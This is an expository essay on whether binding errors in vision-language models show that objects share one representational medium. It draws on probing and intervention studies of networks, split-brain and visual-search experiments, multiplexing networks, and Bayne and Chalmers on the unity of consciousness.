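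The fragmentation reading predicts the same pattern. In Treisman's theory, detecting a lone green circle takes only one feature map, but finding a green L among green Ts and red Ls requires combining information from two maps. Either reading can also explain why distractors like these drew most of Qwen2.5-VL's attention when Haputhanthri and colleagues tested it.

This test therefore favors the view that binding errors settle neither question. To find out whether the objects share a store as well as a code, researchers have to trace where in the network the objects' features meet.

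## Is the code, the store or the read-out shared?

The idea that objects compete in one superposed space fits a network that adds all its objects into a single vector. It less obviously fits a transformer, the kind of network behind most current vision-language models, because a transformer keeps a vector for every patch of the image from the first layer to the last. If a red square covers four patches and a green circle covers four others, the two can stay in separate vectors, at least until the model has to answer a question about one of them.

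To answer this question, researchers can look inside the network for the places where the pairings of colour and shape are intact and the places where they are missing.

### Forty bits of pairings

Huang and colleagues measure pairings in bits. Let O be the list of objects in a scene and Z the network's representation of that scene. The entropy H(O) is the uncertainty about the object list before anyone consults the representation, and H(O | Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Binding information is the difference:

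I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z).

Suppose a scene contains either a red square and a green circle or a green square and a red circle, with equal probability. H(O) is then 1 bit. In the four-unit code described earlier, both scenes produce the total (1, 1, 1, 1), so the total leaves the full bit of uncertainty and contains no binding information. Smolensky's tensor products give the two scenes different grids, so the grid leaves no uncertainty and contains 1 bit of binding information.

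The test scenes were much harder. For each image, Huang and colleagues picked six of eight colours and six of eight shapes, then placed 18 of the 36 possible combinations at random positions, with every chosen colour and shape appearing at least once. About a trillion object lists were possible and equally likely, so H(O) was 39.9 bits. Knowing which colours and shapes are present supplies only 7 of those bits, and the other 32.9 concern which colours go with which shapes.

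They showed the images to DINOv2-Large, a vision network that learned from pictures without captions. It produces a grid of spatial tokens and a summary token, a pooled vector for the whole image. They trained probes to predict whether each possible object was in the scene, and used the probes' remaining uncertainty to estimate H(O | Z).

For the summary token, Huang and colleagues used linear probes, quadratic probes that also multiply pairs of elements, and a deep network that can learn more complicated rules. The probe for the spatial tokens scored every token against a learned query, averaged the tokens, weighted by their scores, and applied a quadratic rule to the average.

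| Representation | Probe | Binding information (of 39.9 bits) | Part not explained by the feature list (of 32.9 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary token | Linear | 5.7 (14.3%) | 0.3 (0.8%) |
| Summary token | Quadratic | 17.9 (44.9%) | 12.5 (37.9%) |
| Summary token | Deep network | 19.4 (48.5%) | 13.9 (42.4%) |
| Spatial tokens | Attention, then quadratic | 36.8 (92.2%) | 31.0 (94.1%) |

The best probe of the summary token left as much uncertainty as a choice among one and a half million equally likely scenes, compared with about nine for the probe of the spatial tokens. When an object was in the picture, the spatial probe's highest score nearly always fell on the object's own patch. The probe could therefore read each object's colour and shape from one place, which looks like separate storage.

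The summary token isn't just a list of features either, since it contains nearly 14 bits that no such list could supply. A linear probe misses almost all of them. (Linear probes did recover the pairings from CLIP's pooled vectors, as Koishigarina and colleagues found, but with two objects instead of eighteen.)

One variant of the quadratic probe gives some evidence about the code. Huang and colleagues made it reuse its weights, so that the same "red" weights served for red squares and red circles, and the same "square" weights for red squares and green squares. It lost only 2.4 of the 17.9 bits. Most of the pairings the quadratic probe found in the summary token therefore follow a common rule for combining colours with shapes, rather than each of the 64 objects having its own arbitrary pattern.

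### Lost on pooling, or never collected

The obvious explanation for the gap is that pooling loses the pairings. In its last layer, DINOv2 computes the summary token and the spatial tokens from the same earlier vectors. Huang and colleagues prove that no layer can add binding information that the layer before it lacked, so those earlier vectors must have contained at least the 36.8 bits that the probe found in the spatial tokens. That information was available to the summary token, but most of it didn't end up there.

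This doesn't show that a single vector can't hold the pairings. DINOv2 is trained to keep its summary token similar across altered views of the same picture, which doesn't obviously require the token to record which of 64 coloured shapes are present. A network trained for a different goal might keep more. The transformers that Uselis and colleagues trained from scratch also produced one vector per image, yet they could match objects in new combinations.

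The comparison is also uneven because it compares one vector with a whole grid of them, and the probe of the grid could pick a different place for every object. A better probe might extract more from the summary token, so 48.5% is a minimum. Huang and colleagues think the true figure is close to that, because the deep network did only slightly better than the much smaller quadratic probe. Their guess is reasonable, but a third kind of probe could show that it is wrong.

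Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026) made a tighter comparison in *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*. They used the same kind of classifier throughout and varied only how they condensed the spatial tokens into one vector. Each image contained a small target among 10 to 50 other objects, some with the target's colour and others with its shape. The target was a red, yellow or purple circle or triangle, and the classifier had to identify which of the six combinations it was.

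Each test image had a partner in which the target had swapped colour, shape or both with another object. Both images had the same number of each colour and shape, so a list of features couldn't distinguish them. A pair counted as correct only if the classifier got both images right, which would happen 2.8% of the time (1 in 36) by guessing.

| How the vector was formed | Both images right |
|---|---|
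| Plain average of all tokens, or the network's own summary | at most 3.5% |
| Average weighted by a learned attention query | 93.5% |
| Average of the tokens at the target's true location | 99.3% |

The plain average and the summary were both nearly perfect when the target appeared alone, but close to guessing in crowded scenes. Poor training can't explain the plain average's failure, because it is a fixed calculation. If the target covers 2 of 600 tokens, a change to those tokens moves the average by only 1/300 as much, and the exchange partly cancels out because another object changes in the opposite direction. The average also picks up every irrelevant difference between scenes. Michalkiewicz and colleagues found that irrelevant changes moved the pooled vectors 7 to 15 times as much as the exchange did.

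So pooling can make pairings practically unreadable while the tokens still contain them. Photographs were harder. The task was to name the colours of two objects of the same kind in one picture, such as two animals. Both answers were right for about 4% of pairs with the pooled vectors and 17% with attention. Even with the true location, the figure was only 33%, so finding the right place isn't the only difficulty in real images.

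None of this shows that a network uses what a probe can decode. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (Li, Salehi and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that it does. The researchers trained probes to tell whether two patches belong to the same object. With DINOv2-Large, the probe was right 90.2% of the time, compared with 72.6% for always answering "different". They then took the part of each token that the probe relied on and shuffled it among the patches. The network got worse at the task its developers had trained it on (its error measure rose from 0.62 to 0.67), and its score for outlining individual objects fell from 35.1 to 28.2. Shuffling any comparable part of the tokens might do some damage, so this evidence is only suggestive. It also concerns which patches belong together, not which colour goes with which shape.

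Li and colleagues also tested a picture of three red cars, two of them identical, and a red boat. The probe separated the individual cars in the middle layers but increasingly grouped them as one object in later layers. The tokens of similar objects can therefore become harder to tell apart even though each object keeps its own place in the grid.

### Competition for attention

If the tokens keep the pairings, binding errors in a vision-language model that receives all of the tokens must have another cause. Haputhanthri and colleagues look for it in attention.

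Their analysis had two parts. The first was the comparison of single objects described earlier, in which Qwen2.5-VL's vectors matched a compositional pattern (r = 0.93) better than a conjunctive one (r = 0.63). The same was true of LLaVA-1.5 (0.83 against 0.56) and, less clearly, of Gemma 3 (0.62 against 0.46). Each image contained only one object, so these figures can't show whether several objects share a store.

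For the second part, they gave Qwen2.5-VL scenes of 50 objects. One was the target, and the rest were split about equally into objects that shared its colour, its shape or neither. The model's attention went mainly to the distractors that shared a feature with the target. This points to competition at read-out, and simple arithmetic shows how such competition could produce a binding error even when the objects are stored perfectly.

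Suppose a model has to report the colour of a green circle, and every object in the scene has its own token. Attention scores each token for how well it matches "circle". It then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives weights that add up to 1. Suppose the circle scores 3, and each red square scores 1 instead of 0 because the codes for the two shapes overlap. With one red square, the circle gets 88% of the weight, so the colour that reaches the answer is mostly green. With eight, the squares together get 52%, so the answer contains more red than green.

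In this example, each token still stores the right colour with the right shape, and the mixing happens only when attention averages over the tokens. Similarity matters as well as number. If the network's vectors for squares and circles were more similar, so that each square scored 2, three squares would be enough. This could produce the link that Savietto and colleagues reported between similar concept vectors and errors, without two objects sharing a store. Real models have many attention heads and can use much sharper scores, so the example shows only that the mechanism is possible.

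### Pointing at one object at a time

In Treisman's theory, people avoid binding errors by attending to one object at a time. Haputhanthri and colleagues tested whether a network could do something similar by writing down each object's coordinates before describing it.

They first examined Molmo, a vision-language model whose developers had already trained it to point in this way. As Molmo wrote each object's coordinates, its attention centred on that object, most closely in layer 19, although the training had never specified where attention should go. When the researchers replaced the attention pattern for one object with that of a later object in the sequence, Molmo skipped ahead and continued from the later object, so the attention was controlling the search.

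Next they trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL on 2,000 search scenes of 50 coloured letters. One learned to answer immediately, and the other learned to list the position, shape and colour of the letters one by one before answering. The training targets came from six combinations, such as a blue H, and the test targets from ten others, such as a green L.

Both versions were nearly perfect on scenes with one target, but only the pointing version remained accurate on scenes with more. In a counting task, both were trained on up to ten objects and tested on 11 to 15. The version that answered immediately fell to 0%, while the pointing version still did well. Before this training, Qwen2.5-VL had counted extremely poorly when told to point.

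The tests by Haputhanthri and colleagues support a narrower claim than their conclusion that pointing eliminates binding errors. The immediate version fails when all 50 letters in a scene are targets, but this isn't a binding error because there is no other object to take a feature from. The researchers attribute the failure to a shortcut the model learned from scenes with one target. Similarly, a model that never had to answer "12" in training may fail to do so for reasons unrelated to binding.

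Better evidence is that Qwen2.5-VL, after learning to point, attended much less to distractors and more to the target. The model also did worse when it wrote dots instead of coordinates, or described each object before locating it, so the extra text alone can't explain the improvement.

With pointing, the network seems to process objects at different times but with the same machinery. The same attention heads deal with each object in turn. The features probably remain reusable too, because the pointing model could find letters in colours that had never been the target in training. This is an inference, because Haputhanthri and colleagues report the similarity figures for the original models, not the retrained one. Campbell and colleagues had predicted that training on scenes with several objects would reduce binding errors by eliminating compositional representations. Serial attention can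 reduce the errors while keeping those representations.

Binding errors are therefore better evidence of sharing than accurate binding is of separation. A true binding error implies that the objects share something, but accurate binding doesn't imply that they share nothing. A network could keep objects in a shared medium from interfering with each other, much as a timetable keeps trains on a single track from colliding. So a steady fall in binding errors from one generation of models to the next would not show that the models were becoming more divided.

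### Places as labels

A network that stores objects in separate tokens still has to find the right token. Assouel and colleagues found that vision-language models do this using vectors they call position IDs, each of which represents a place in the scene regardless of what is there.

Their main task was to complete a description. Given a picture of a red square and a green circle and the words "a red square and a", the model should continue with "green circle". In Qwen2-VL, this took three steps:

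1. Attention heads in layers 12 to 16 find the position ID of the object in the text, the red square.
2. Heads in layers 18 and 19 select the position ID of the object still to be described.
3. Heads in layers 20 to 27 use that ID to retrieve the features at that place, green and circle.

To check that the models rely on these IDs, Assouel and colleagues edited them while the models processed realistic computer-generated pictures of two animals in different colours. Subtracting the ID for one side and adding the ID for the other made the models name the wrong animal's colour. This worked more than 79% of the time in all seven models, whichever of the three steps the researchers edited. The figure is somewhat inflated because they tried a range of edit strengths and numbers of heads and reported the best result, but an edit that works this reliably must be acting on something the model uses.

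The IDs also carry over between tasks. IDs extracted from the description task improved several models' answers to questions such as which colour is directly above a given object. In Qwen2.5-VL-32B, disabling the 250 heads (out of 2,560) most involved in these steps reduced counting accuracy to 0%, while disabling the 500 least involved left it near 70%. The read-out therefore seems to be shared, in the sense that a fairly small set of heads gives access to every object.

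Do binding errors arise when this indexing fails? As described earlier, the IDs are weaker when objects share many features, and accuracy partly recovers when the researchers insert the average ID for the same place from scenes with distinct objects. They did this by replacing the output of the selection heads. In these four models, the change recovered between 11% and 50% of the lost accuracy:

| Model | Distinct features | Shared features | Shared features, ID replaced | Part of the loss recovered |
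|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 70.3% | 27.5% | 32.1% | 11% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 75.0% | 41.2% | 51.6% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 91.2% | 69.0% | 80.1% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.9% | 51.2% | 62.3% | 29% |

The replacement doesn't change the image tokens, so when it corrects a wrong answer, the object's features must already have been readable and the model was reading from the wrong place. Indexing failures therefore cause some of the errors. The LLaVA models and the larger Qwen model still had most of their loss after the replacement, either because the inserted IDs were imperfect or because something else was also wrong.

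The replacement also tells the model where the missing object is, which is part of the solution. A model can get that part wrong by matching "red square" in the text to a red circle in the picture, then describing the square as the missing object. This is a failure to use colour and shape together, but it doesn't have to produce an object that isn't in the picture. The scenes with shared features contained every combination of their colours and shapes, so any recombination of those features described an object in the scene. In terms of the paper records described earlier, the model may have drawn the wrong card from the tray, one with its colour and shape recorded correctly.

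Faulty indexing would also help explain why most of the misbindings that Xu and colleagues counted came from a direct neighbour. If an ID is slightly off, the model is most likely to read the place next to the correct one.

### Position information in the background

Assouel and colleagues concluded that the IDs are local to each object. When they asked models for the colour of a particular shape and swapped the IDs in the tokens covering two objects, the models gave the other object's colour. This would fit with separate stores, each with its own label.

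In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2-VL-7B an image of three coloured squares in a row and asked for the colour of one square, identified by its position relative to another. A probe trained on the squares' own tokens to distinguish left, middle and right also worked on the empty background, dividing the whole image into three strips, one for each square.

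Cui and colleagues replaced the left and right squares' tokens with tokens from another image, chosen so that the colours stayed the same and only the order information changed. This didn't reliably change the model's answer. When they also replaced the background strips' tokens, the model switched its answer to the square on the other side.

The language model can also build its own labels. When Cui and colleagues removed the order information from the vision encoder, accuracy dropped but stayed above chance, and new order information appeared on the squares' tokens in the middle layers. They regard this as a backup and the encoder's spread-out information as the main source.

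The two findings may be compatible. Assouel and colleagues inserted the exchanged IDs at double strength, which could have overridden whatever the background contained. They also asked about a named shape, while Cui and colleagues asked about relative position, which depends more on the layout of the whole scene.

Strengthening the spread-out information corrected many mistakes about whether one object in a photograph was to the left of, to the right of, above or below another. Adding the order directions to every image token fixed 54.5% of Qwen2-VL-2B's errors and 40.2% of Gemma 3 4B's, while random directions fixed 13.1% and 9.6%. Cui and colleagues chose the strength separately for each question, which favours the method, but they report that the gains persisted when they set the strength in advance on other images. These errors joined objects to the wrong relation rather than the wrong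 colour, but they again suggest that the weak point is information about place.

Of the three kinds of sharing, a shared read-out has the best support in models that receive all the spatial tokens. It explains how an error can occur when the stored pairing is intact, and why a better index or a slower search can correct it. The similarities between tokens are also good evidence for a shared code, which probably contributes to the errors by drawing attention to the wrong objects. The evidence for a shared store comes mostly from pooled vectors, such as DINOv2's summary token and the additive scene vectors in CLIP. "One superposed space" is a fair description of those vectors but not of a grid of tokens.

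But the tokens in the grid exchange information in every layer, and a token in an empty part of the picture can help determine which square the model describes. Keeping the objects apart from the start makes it easier to judge how much of the interference comes from this mixing.

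## Does interference stop when the medium is divided?

If objects interfere because they share a medium, dividing the medium should stop the interference. Surgeons have divided some people's brains, and researchers have divided pictures before giving them to a network. Other researchers have done the reverse and built networks that force unrelated inputs into a single vector.

### Two grids for two hemispheres

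Each hemisphere of the brain receives the opposite half of the visual field. The hemispheres exchange this information mainly through the corpus callosum, a bundle of nerve fibres that surgeons sometimes cut to treat severe epilepsy. Gazzaniga (1987), in *Perceptual and Attentional Processes Following Callosal Section in Humans*, reports that these "split-brain" patients can't tell whether simple patterns in the two halves of the field match. One patient, J.W., watched two lights blink in quick succession, which normally looks like movement. In a typical block of trials, he always saw movement when both lights were in the same half of the field, and never when there was one in each half.

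In 1985, Holtzman and Gazzaniga used this separation to test for interference. They showed J.W. and two controls with intact brains a three-by-three grid in each half of the visual field. An X appeared in four cells of each grid, one after another. After a pause, an X moved through four cells of one grid, and the person had to say whether it followed the same path as before. When the two grids had shown the same path, the controls did better than J.W. When the paths differed, the controls fell to chance, while J.W. did as well as when they matched.

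In Gazzaniga's view, the controls automatically combined the grids into one large problem, while each of J.W.'s hemispheres had a small one. The single-medium view predicts this result, but it comes from one unusual patient. Most split-brain patients show little cognitive ability in the right hemisphere, so researchers can run such tests on only a few. Gazzaniga adds that patients typically show less interference between conflicting tasks than controls, but don't perform better overall. He attributes this lack of advantage mostly to the design of those experiments, some of which required the hemispheres to respond in turn.

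Luck and colleagues tested four patients in studies from 1989 and 1994. The patients and a control group searched for a target made of a red square and a blue square joined together, among copies of it rotated by 180 degrees. Every item contained both colours, so finding the target required knowing how they were arranged. The 2, 4 or 8 items were either all on one side or divided equally between the sides. Shipp (2011), in *Interhemispheric integration in visual search*, gives the time that each additional item added to the search:

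| Group | All items on one side | Items divided between the sides |
|---|---|---|
| Split-brain patients | 49.2 ms | 27.8 ms |
| Controls | 44.7 ms | 39.4 ms |

The patients scanned divided displays nearly twice as fast as one-sided ones, and faster than the controls did. The controls' speed did not differ significantly between the two kinds of display. Items were twice as dense in the one-sided displays, which may have slowed the search, but the controls saw these displays too and were only slightly slower on them.

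A faster search doesn't necessarily involve less interference. Shipp points out that a one-sided display left one hemisphere to search every item while the other contributed nothing. Two hemispheres searching independently would therefore explain why the patients searched two-sided displays faster. The faster search is evidence that each separated hemisphere has its own read-out, but not that the items had been distorting one another's representations.

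### What stays connected after the operation

The operation leaves structures below the cortex connected, and Gazzaniga concludes that the patients still have one attention system. In one of his experiments, J.W. saw an arrow in each half of the visual field. Shortly afterwards, a digit appeared in a box on the left or the right, and he had to say whether it was odd or even. When the arrows pointed in opposite directions, his response times were most like those on trials with no arrows, so he apparently couldn't prepare for both boxes at once, one with each hemisphere. This is compatible with the search results if searching for a target and deliberately preparing for a location depend on different systems.

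Memory tests also showed interference between the hemispheres. One hemisphere learned a list of 10 words while the other learned 2, 10 or 20. J.W. and another patient, V.P., recognised the 10 words better when the other hemisphere had fewer words to learn. The effect was significant for J.W. and for the two patients combined, but not for V.P. alone. An earlier experiment with geometric shapes had a similar result. Gazzaniga infers that the hemispheres draw on a common pool of resources, which is the kind of inference Navon criticised.

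Whatever the explanation, the words learned by one hemisphere reduced the other's accuracy, although the two couldn't compare simple patterns. The result doesn't suggest that any words crossed over. Interference in the broad sense can therefore occur without a store in which contents mix, so a test of the single-medium view should count swaps separately from other errors.

Cutting the callosum may also remove abilities, so the result may not simply be two smaller copies of the original system. *Guided Visual Search Is a Left-Hemisphere Process in Split-Brain Patients* reports that in three patients, only the left hemisphere could limit a search to the relevant items. The right hemisphere couldn't do this even when it searched faster than the left. People with intact brains could do it in both halves of the visual field, so the right hemisphere probably depends on the callosum for this ability.

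### Separate fields in a connected brain

People with an intact callosum sometimes show the same independence. In 2005, Alvarez and Cavanagh asked people to keep their eyes on the centre of a screen while tracking several moving targets. As Alvarez, Gill and Cavanagh (2012) explain in *Anatomical Constraints on Attention*, people could track twice as many targets when these were split between the left and right halves of the visual field as when they were all in one half. Tracking targets on the left seemed to use none of the capacity for tracking those on the right.

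Ordinary visual search shows little of this independence. Alvarez and colleagues suspected that selecting by location explains the difference. Tracking requires people to attend to several places and ignore others, while in a search any item could be the target. They asked 14 people to find a T lying on its side among 17 Ls. Before the letters appeared, between 2 and 10 of the positions turned white for half a second, and the T always appeared at one of them.

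People found the T faster when the relevant positions were in both halves of the field. When the researchers left out the irrelevant letters, so people didn't have to select positions, the advantage was small and came mainly from the largest displays. When the relevant letters were white and the others black, so people could select by colour, there was no reliable advantage.

In another experiment, Alvarez and colleagues monitored eye movements and always put the T in the middle ring of letters, so people didn't have to remember any positions. Dividing the letters helped again when people had to select by location, at least with four relevant letters, and made no difference in ordinary search. But the difference between the two tasks was not statistically reliable in this experiment, so the evidence that they differ comes mainly from the earlier one.

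Even ordinary visual search may be partly divided between the brain's hemispheres. Shipp gave six people a version of Luck and colleagues' task with equal spacing between items. When the target was present, they scanned 21% faster if the items were split between the left and right halves of the visual field. When it was absent, the gain was 5% and not significant. Shipp suggests that items compete for attention mostly within each hemisphere, and that a later stage shared by both checks them one at a time.

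Even in a connected brain, whether the two halves of the visual field interfere depends on the task. In Holtzman and Gazzaniga's experiment, people with connected brains combined the two grids even when this hurt their performance. Yet such people can track targets on the left and right with almost no interference, so an absence of interference doesn't show that a mind is divided.

Strong and Alvarez (2020), in *Hemifield-specific control of spatial attention and working memory*, caution that better performance when a display is divided between the two halves of the visual field isn't conclusive evidence that each half has its own attention system. Crowding could contribute, for example, because objects crowd one another more within one half of the field than across the midline, even when they are the same distance apart.

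### One picture or three

With a network, researchers can divide the picture instead. Campbell and colleagues did this with 200 analogy problems, each consisting of three pairs of coloured shapes. The model had to decide which of two target pairs had the same relations as a source pair, such as the same shape but different colours. In one condition, all six objects were in a single image. In the other, the model received three images in sequence, with one pair in each. The researchers also tested whether the models could list the features of every object, identify single features of particular objects, and describe the relations within each pair. The table gives accuracy with one image, then with three:

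| Model | All features | Single features | Relations | Analogy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4v | 85% → 100% | 95% → 98% | 80% → 91% | 91% → 99% |
| GPT-4o | 97% → 100% | 86% → 94% | 88% → 98% | 99% → 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 92% → 99% | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini Ultra 1.5 | 100% → 100% | 81% → 83% | 84% → 89% | 56% → 60% |

GPT-4v failed to list all the features correctly in about 30 of the 200 problems when the features were in one image, and in none of the problems when they were split across three images. The same network read all three images, so the improvement didn't require a second network or a second code.

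Campbell and colleagues report a significant improvement wherever a model wasn't already near the ceiling. That overstates the result for Gemini, which gained only 2 to 5 points, with overlapping confidence intervals. Gemini listed every feature correctly in both conditions but answered only 81% of the questions about single features when the objects were in one image. It had evidently represented the features, so it probably had trouble finding the object each question referred to. Splitting the image did little to help, and Gemini still did poorly on the analogies.

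Splitting the image also reduced the number of objects per image from six to two, and it separated the pairs in advance, so the model didn't have to work out which objects belonged together. A vision encoder that processes each image separately can't mix information between them, but the language model still can when it reads all three. The scores don't show which of these changes mattered or distinguish swaps from omissions. The same network can therefore do better when it receives the objects in smaller groups, but the experiment doesn't show that a shared store caused the original errors.

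### Forty sentences in one vector

Engineers have tried the opposite, putting inputs that have nothing to do with one another through a network together. They call this multiplexing, after the practice of sending several signals down one line, and they do it to save computing time. In the system that Murahari, Jimenez and colleagues (2022) describe in *DataMUX*, each of N inputs goes through its own fixed random transformation, φ, and the system averages the results:

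x = (φ₁(x₁) + φ₂(x₂) + … + φ_N(x_N)) / N

The network processes x as if it were a single input, and a final stage turns the output into N separate answers. The transformations label the inputs so that this stage can distinguish them.

To see why random labels work, suppose that each input is a list of 100 numbers, all +1 or −1, and that its label is another random list of the same kind. The system multiplies each input by its label, element by element, and adds up the results. To check whether the first input was a particular pattern, it multiplies that pattern by the first label and takes the dot product with the total. If the pattern matches, the first input contributes 100. Each other input contributes a random amount, typically about 10 in either direction, because most pluses and minuses cancel out. With 2 inputs, the signal is 100 and the noise is about 10. With 40 inputs, the noise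 grows to about 10 × √39 = 62, which is enough to cause frequent errors. With 40 inputs and lists of 10,000 numbers, the signal would be 10,000 and the noise only about 620. Interference in a shared store therefore depends on its size as well as on how much it holds.

Without the transformations, Murahari and colleagues found that a simple network's accuracy on handwritten digits fell roughly as 1/N when it processed N digits at once. A network that could tell which digits were present but not which input each came from would show the same decline, so this failure is a version of the superposition catastrophe. Random transformations raised accuracy to about 78% with eight digits at once, compared with 95% for one digit alone.

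Language networks did better. Processing 40 sentences at once lowered accuracy by only 2 percentage points when the task was judging whether each expressed a positive or negative opinion. For the harder task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, Murahari and colleagues report a drop of less than 4 points at 40 inputs in their abstract but 10 to 15 points in their results.

In *MIMONets*, Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2023) developed a similar method for photographs. The network attaches a random key to each image after the first layer, adds the images together, and separates them near the end. Training encourages the layers in between to preserve dot products, which keeps the images from becoming harder to tell apart.

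One version of the network always has four channels. It can take four different images, two images that fill two channels each, or one image that fills all four. The weights are the same in every case.

| Different images at once | Correct, 10 kinds of object | Correct, 100 kinds of object |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.1% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 96.4% | 80.5% |
| 4 | 95.4% | 78.2% |

The loss is real but small, and it is larger when there are more kinds of object to tell apart. Interference may not cause all of it, because when one image fills several channels, the network averages several answers about it, which by itself improves accuracy. Putting different images in the channels removes some of this benefit.

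Later systems also lose accuracy gradually. In *Semantic Multiplexing* (2025), going from two tasks at a time to eight lowered accuracy from 97.0% to 93.1% with 10 kinds of object and from 81.3% to 71.2% with 100. *Superposed Inference for Hyperdimensional Computing* (Zhao, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler kind of classifier on ten datasets. The system added the labelled inputs together before encoding, the step that takes the most computation, and used separate classifiers trained to read out each answer despite the interference. It also reduced interference by taking turns. When the classifiers were least confident, it put the input through the same encoder again on its own. The system ran about twice as fast, and average accuracy fell by 2.67 points.

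### When one sequence redirects another's attention

Menet and colleagues argue that the language tasks in the DataMUX study were too easy to reveal a serious problem, because networks can do them without attention. They tested DataMUX on associative recall, a binding task in which a network reads pairs of symbols and then gives the partner of one of them. An ordinary transformer reading one sequence at a time was right 98.5% of the time, but DataMUX reading two at once was right only 20% of the time.

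The proposed cause is that attention computes a single score for each pair of positions by combining the matches from both sequences. Suppose sequence A needs information from its third position and sequence B from its first. On its own, A's scores for its three positions would be 0, 0 and 4, which puts about 96% of the attention on the third. B's scores would be 4, 0 and 0. The sums are 4, 0 and 4, so the first and third positions each get about 50% of the attention. A then retrieves a mixture of the right symbol and the wrong one.

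In this example, the wrong symbol also comes from A, and B only changes where the network looks. So one input can cause a binding error in another without contributing any features to the error. This also means that an error that joins two features from the same scene may not come from competition within that scene.

Menet and colleagues' own version, whose attention keeps the scores for different inputs nearly separate, was right 96.5% of the time with two sequences. It also separates the inputs again between layers, so the change in attention may not fully explain the accuracy. Still, the result shows that two sequences can share the same vectors during attention with little interference, provided the read-out keeps them apart.

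These networks show that interference does not imply representational unity. Forty unrelated sentences can share a store, a code and most of a read-out, and reduce one another's accuracy, without forming one scene or being represented as related to one another, which unity would require.

### Moving one object to another vector

To find out whether a shared store causes swaps, an experiment should change only which objects are stored together. For example, a network could store a scene of four objects in two vectors, two objects in each. In one run, a red square would share a vector with a green circle. In another, the square would share a vector with a blue triangle, and the circle would take the triangle's place in the other vector. The network would describe the same four objects in both runs, with the same weights, code and training.

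If the objects interfere in the store, the network should call the square green more often when it shares a vector with the green circle, and blue more often when it shares one with the blue triangle. If the errors come only from similar codes or from competition at read-out, changing which objects share a vector should make no difference. The read-out would have to search both vectors together, because if it selected one vector and then searched only that one, its errors would also tend to come from objects in the same vector. Training would have to include every arrangement equally often, so that the network didn't get more practice with one of them.

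Menet and colleagues' four-channel network comes close to this design, since its weights stay fixed while the number of different images changes. *RevMUX* (2024) describes a way to multiplex inputs through an already trained language model, so researchers could also run the experiment on models that were not built for multiplexing.

Either kind of experiment would have to count swaps as well as total errors. If four unrelated photographs were each equally likely to show any of 10 kinds of object, a random wrong answer about one would match at least one of the other three 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³). A much higher rate would suggest that the network was attributing one photograph's contents to another.

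Object-slot models would take the division further by trying to give each object its own vector. Campbell and colleagues suggest them as a remedy for binding errors, and cite work in which slots greatly improved visual reasoning without making the network process objects one at a time. They don't report how often such models swap features. If each slot really held only one object, any remaining swaps would come from the read-out or from mixing before the objects reached their slots. Researchers would have to check that each slot does hold only one object, because a slot with parts of two would be a shared store again.

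## Would one medium make one unified representation or one subject?

Even if the experiment with two vectors supported a shared store, a defender of unity would have to establish step 5, that a network holding all its objects in a single store represents them as one integrated scene. A bolder defender might add that the scene appears to a single subject.

### What a swap is evidence about

In *What is the Unity of Consciousness?*, Bayne and Chalmers (2003) distinguish several ways in which conscious states can be unified. Their definitions are about experiences, but the first two also work for a network's representations if we replace "experienced" with "represented".

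| Kind of unity | Two states have it when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Objectual | they present their contents as belonging to one object | the red and the rectangular shape of a book |
| Spatial | they place objects in a common space | a car to the left of a tree |
| Subject | the same subject has both at the same time | any two of a person's current experiences |
| Subsumptive | a single encompassing conscious state includes both | seeing a book while feeling a pain |

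A colour swap bears on objectual unity, which connects the features of a single object. Bayne and Chalmers describe the binding problem as largely the problem of how objectual unity is possible. But step 5 is about connections between objects. The colour of a book and the shape of a car have no objectual unity, and that is not a defect in the mind that represents them.

A representation that swaps features can still have objectual unity, because Bayne and Chalmers's definition doesn't require the object to exist. A representation of a wrongly joined red circle has as much objectual unity as one of a real red square.

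Spatial unity is closer to what step 5 requires, because it relates one object to another. The evidence for it in networks comes mostly from work on position. Cui and colleagues found order information in the background of the image, which suggests that Qwen2-VL places the coloured squares within a common layout. A swapped colour doesn't reveal this relation between the squares.

Bayne and Chalmers also mention neurophysiological unity, which requires conscious states to involve a single area or mechanism in the brain. This is the kind of unity on their list closest to a shared medium. They set it aside as distinct from subsumptive unity, but allow that the two might be related.

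The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Descartes's argument that his mind could not be made of matter because he could find no parts in it, and Kant's reply that we can't infer what minds are made of from the unity of consciousness. Kant thought it no more mysterious for many components acting together to achieve unity than for something without parts to achieve it. If Kant was right, representing every object in one vector wouldn't by itself explain how the objects form one scene.

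### Two conversations on a bad line

The argument for step 5 is causal. In the imagined network, changing the circle from green to blue changes the network's likely output about the square. The two representations therefore belong to one causal system, whereas letters in a filing cabinet are only stored together, and rewriting one doesn't change the others.

But this kind of connection also exists between two telephone calls with crosstalk, which Navon and Miller used as their model of interference. Suppose one caller is arranging dinner for seven o'clock while a stranger on another call says a train is at nine. The first caller's friend hears the wrong voice and writes down "dinner at nine". This is a kind of binding error, because it attaches a time to the wrong event. It shows that the calls affect each other, but they are still two conversations, and nobody on either call can work out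 whether the dinner clashes with the train.

Nothing uses the contents of the telephone calls in relation to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why this matters with the example of someone who is conscious of a computer and of a car in the driveway. If the two contents were not unified, the person couldn't tell whether the car was the same colour as an icon on the screen, or whether it was to the left of the computer. The networks that process forty unrelated sentences in one vector likewise don't use the sentences' contents in relation to each other.

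A defender can reply that the callers have separate purposes, whereas the square and the circle both serve the task of describing a picture. Requiring a common task does exclude the telephone calls, but parts of a common task can be done without bringing their contents together. Two clerks in separate rooms can each copy half of a document without knowing what the other half says. A network could likewise produce "a red square and a green circle" one object at a time.

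The requirement has to be stricter, so that some answers depend on both contents in combination. Suppose a square and a circle are each independently red or green with equal probability, and the question is whether their colours match. Someone who knows only one shape's colour has a 50% chance of being right, while someone who knows both colours can always answer correctly.

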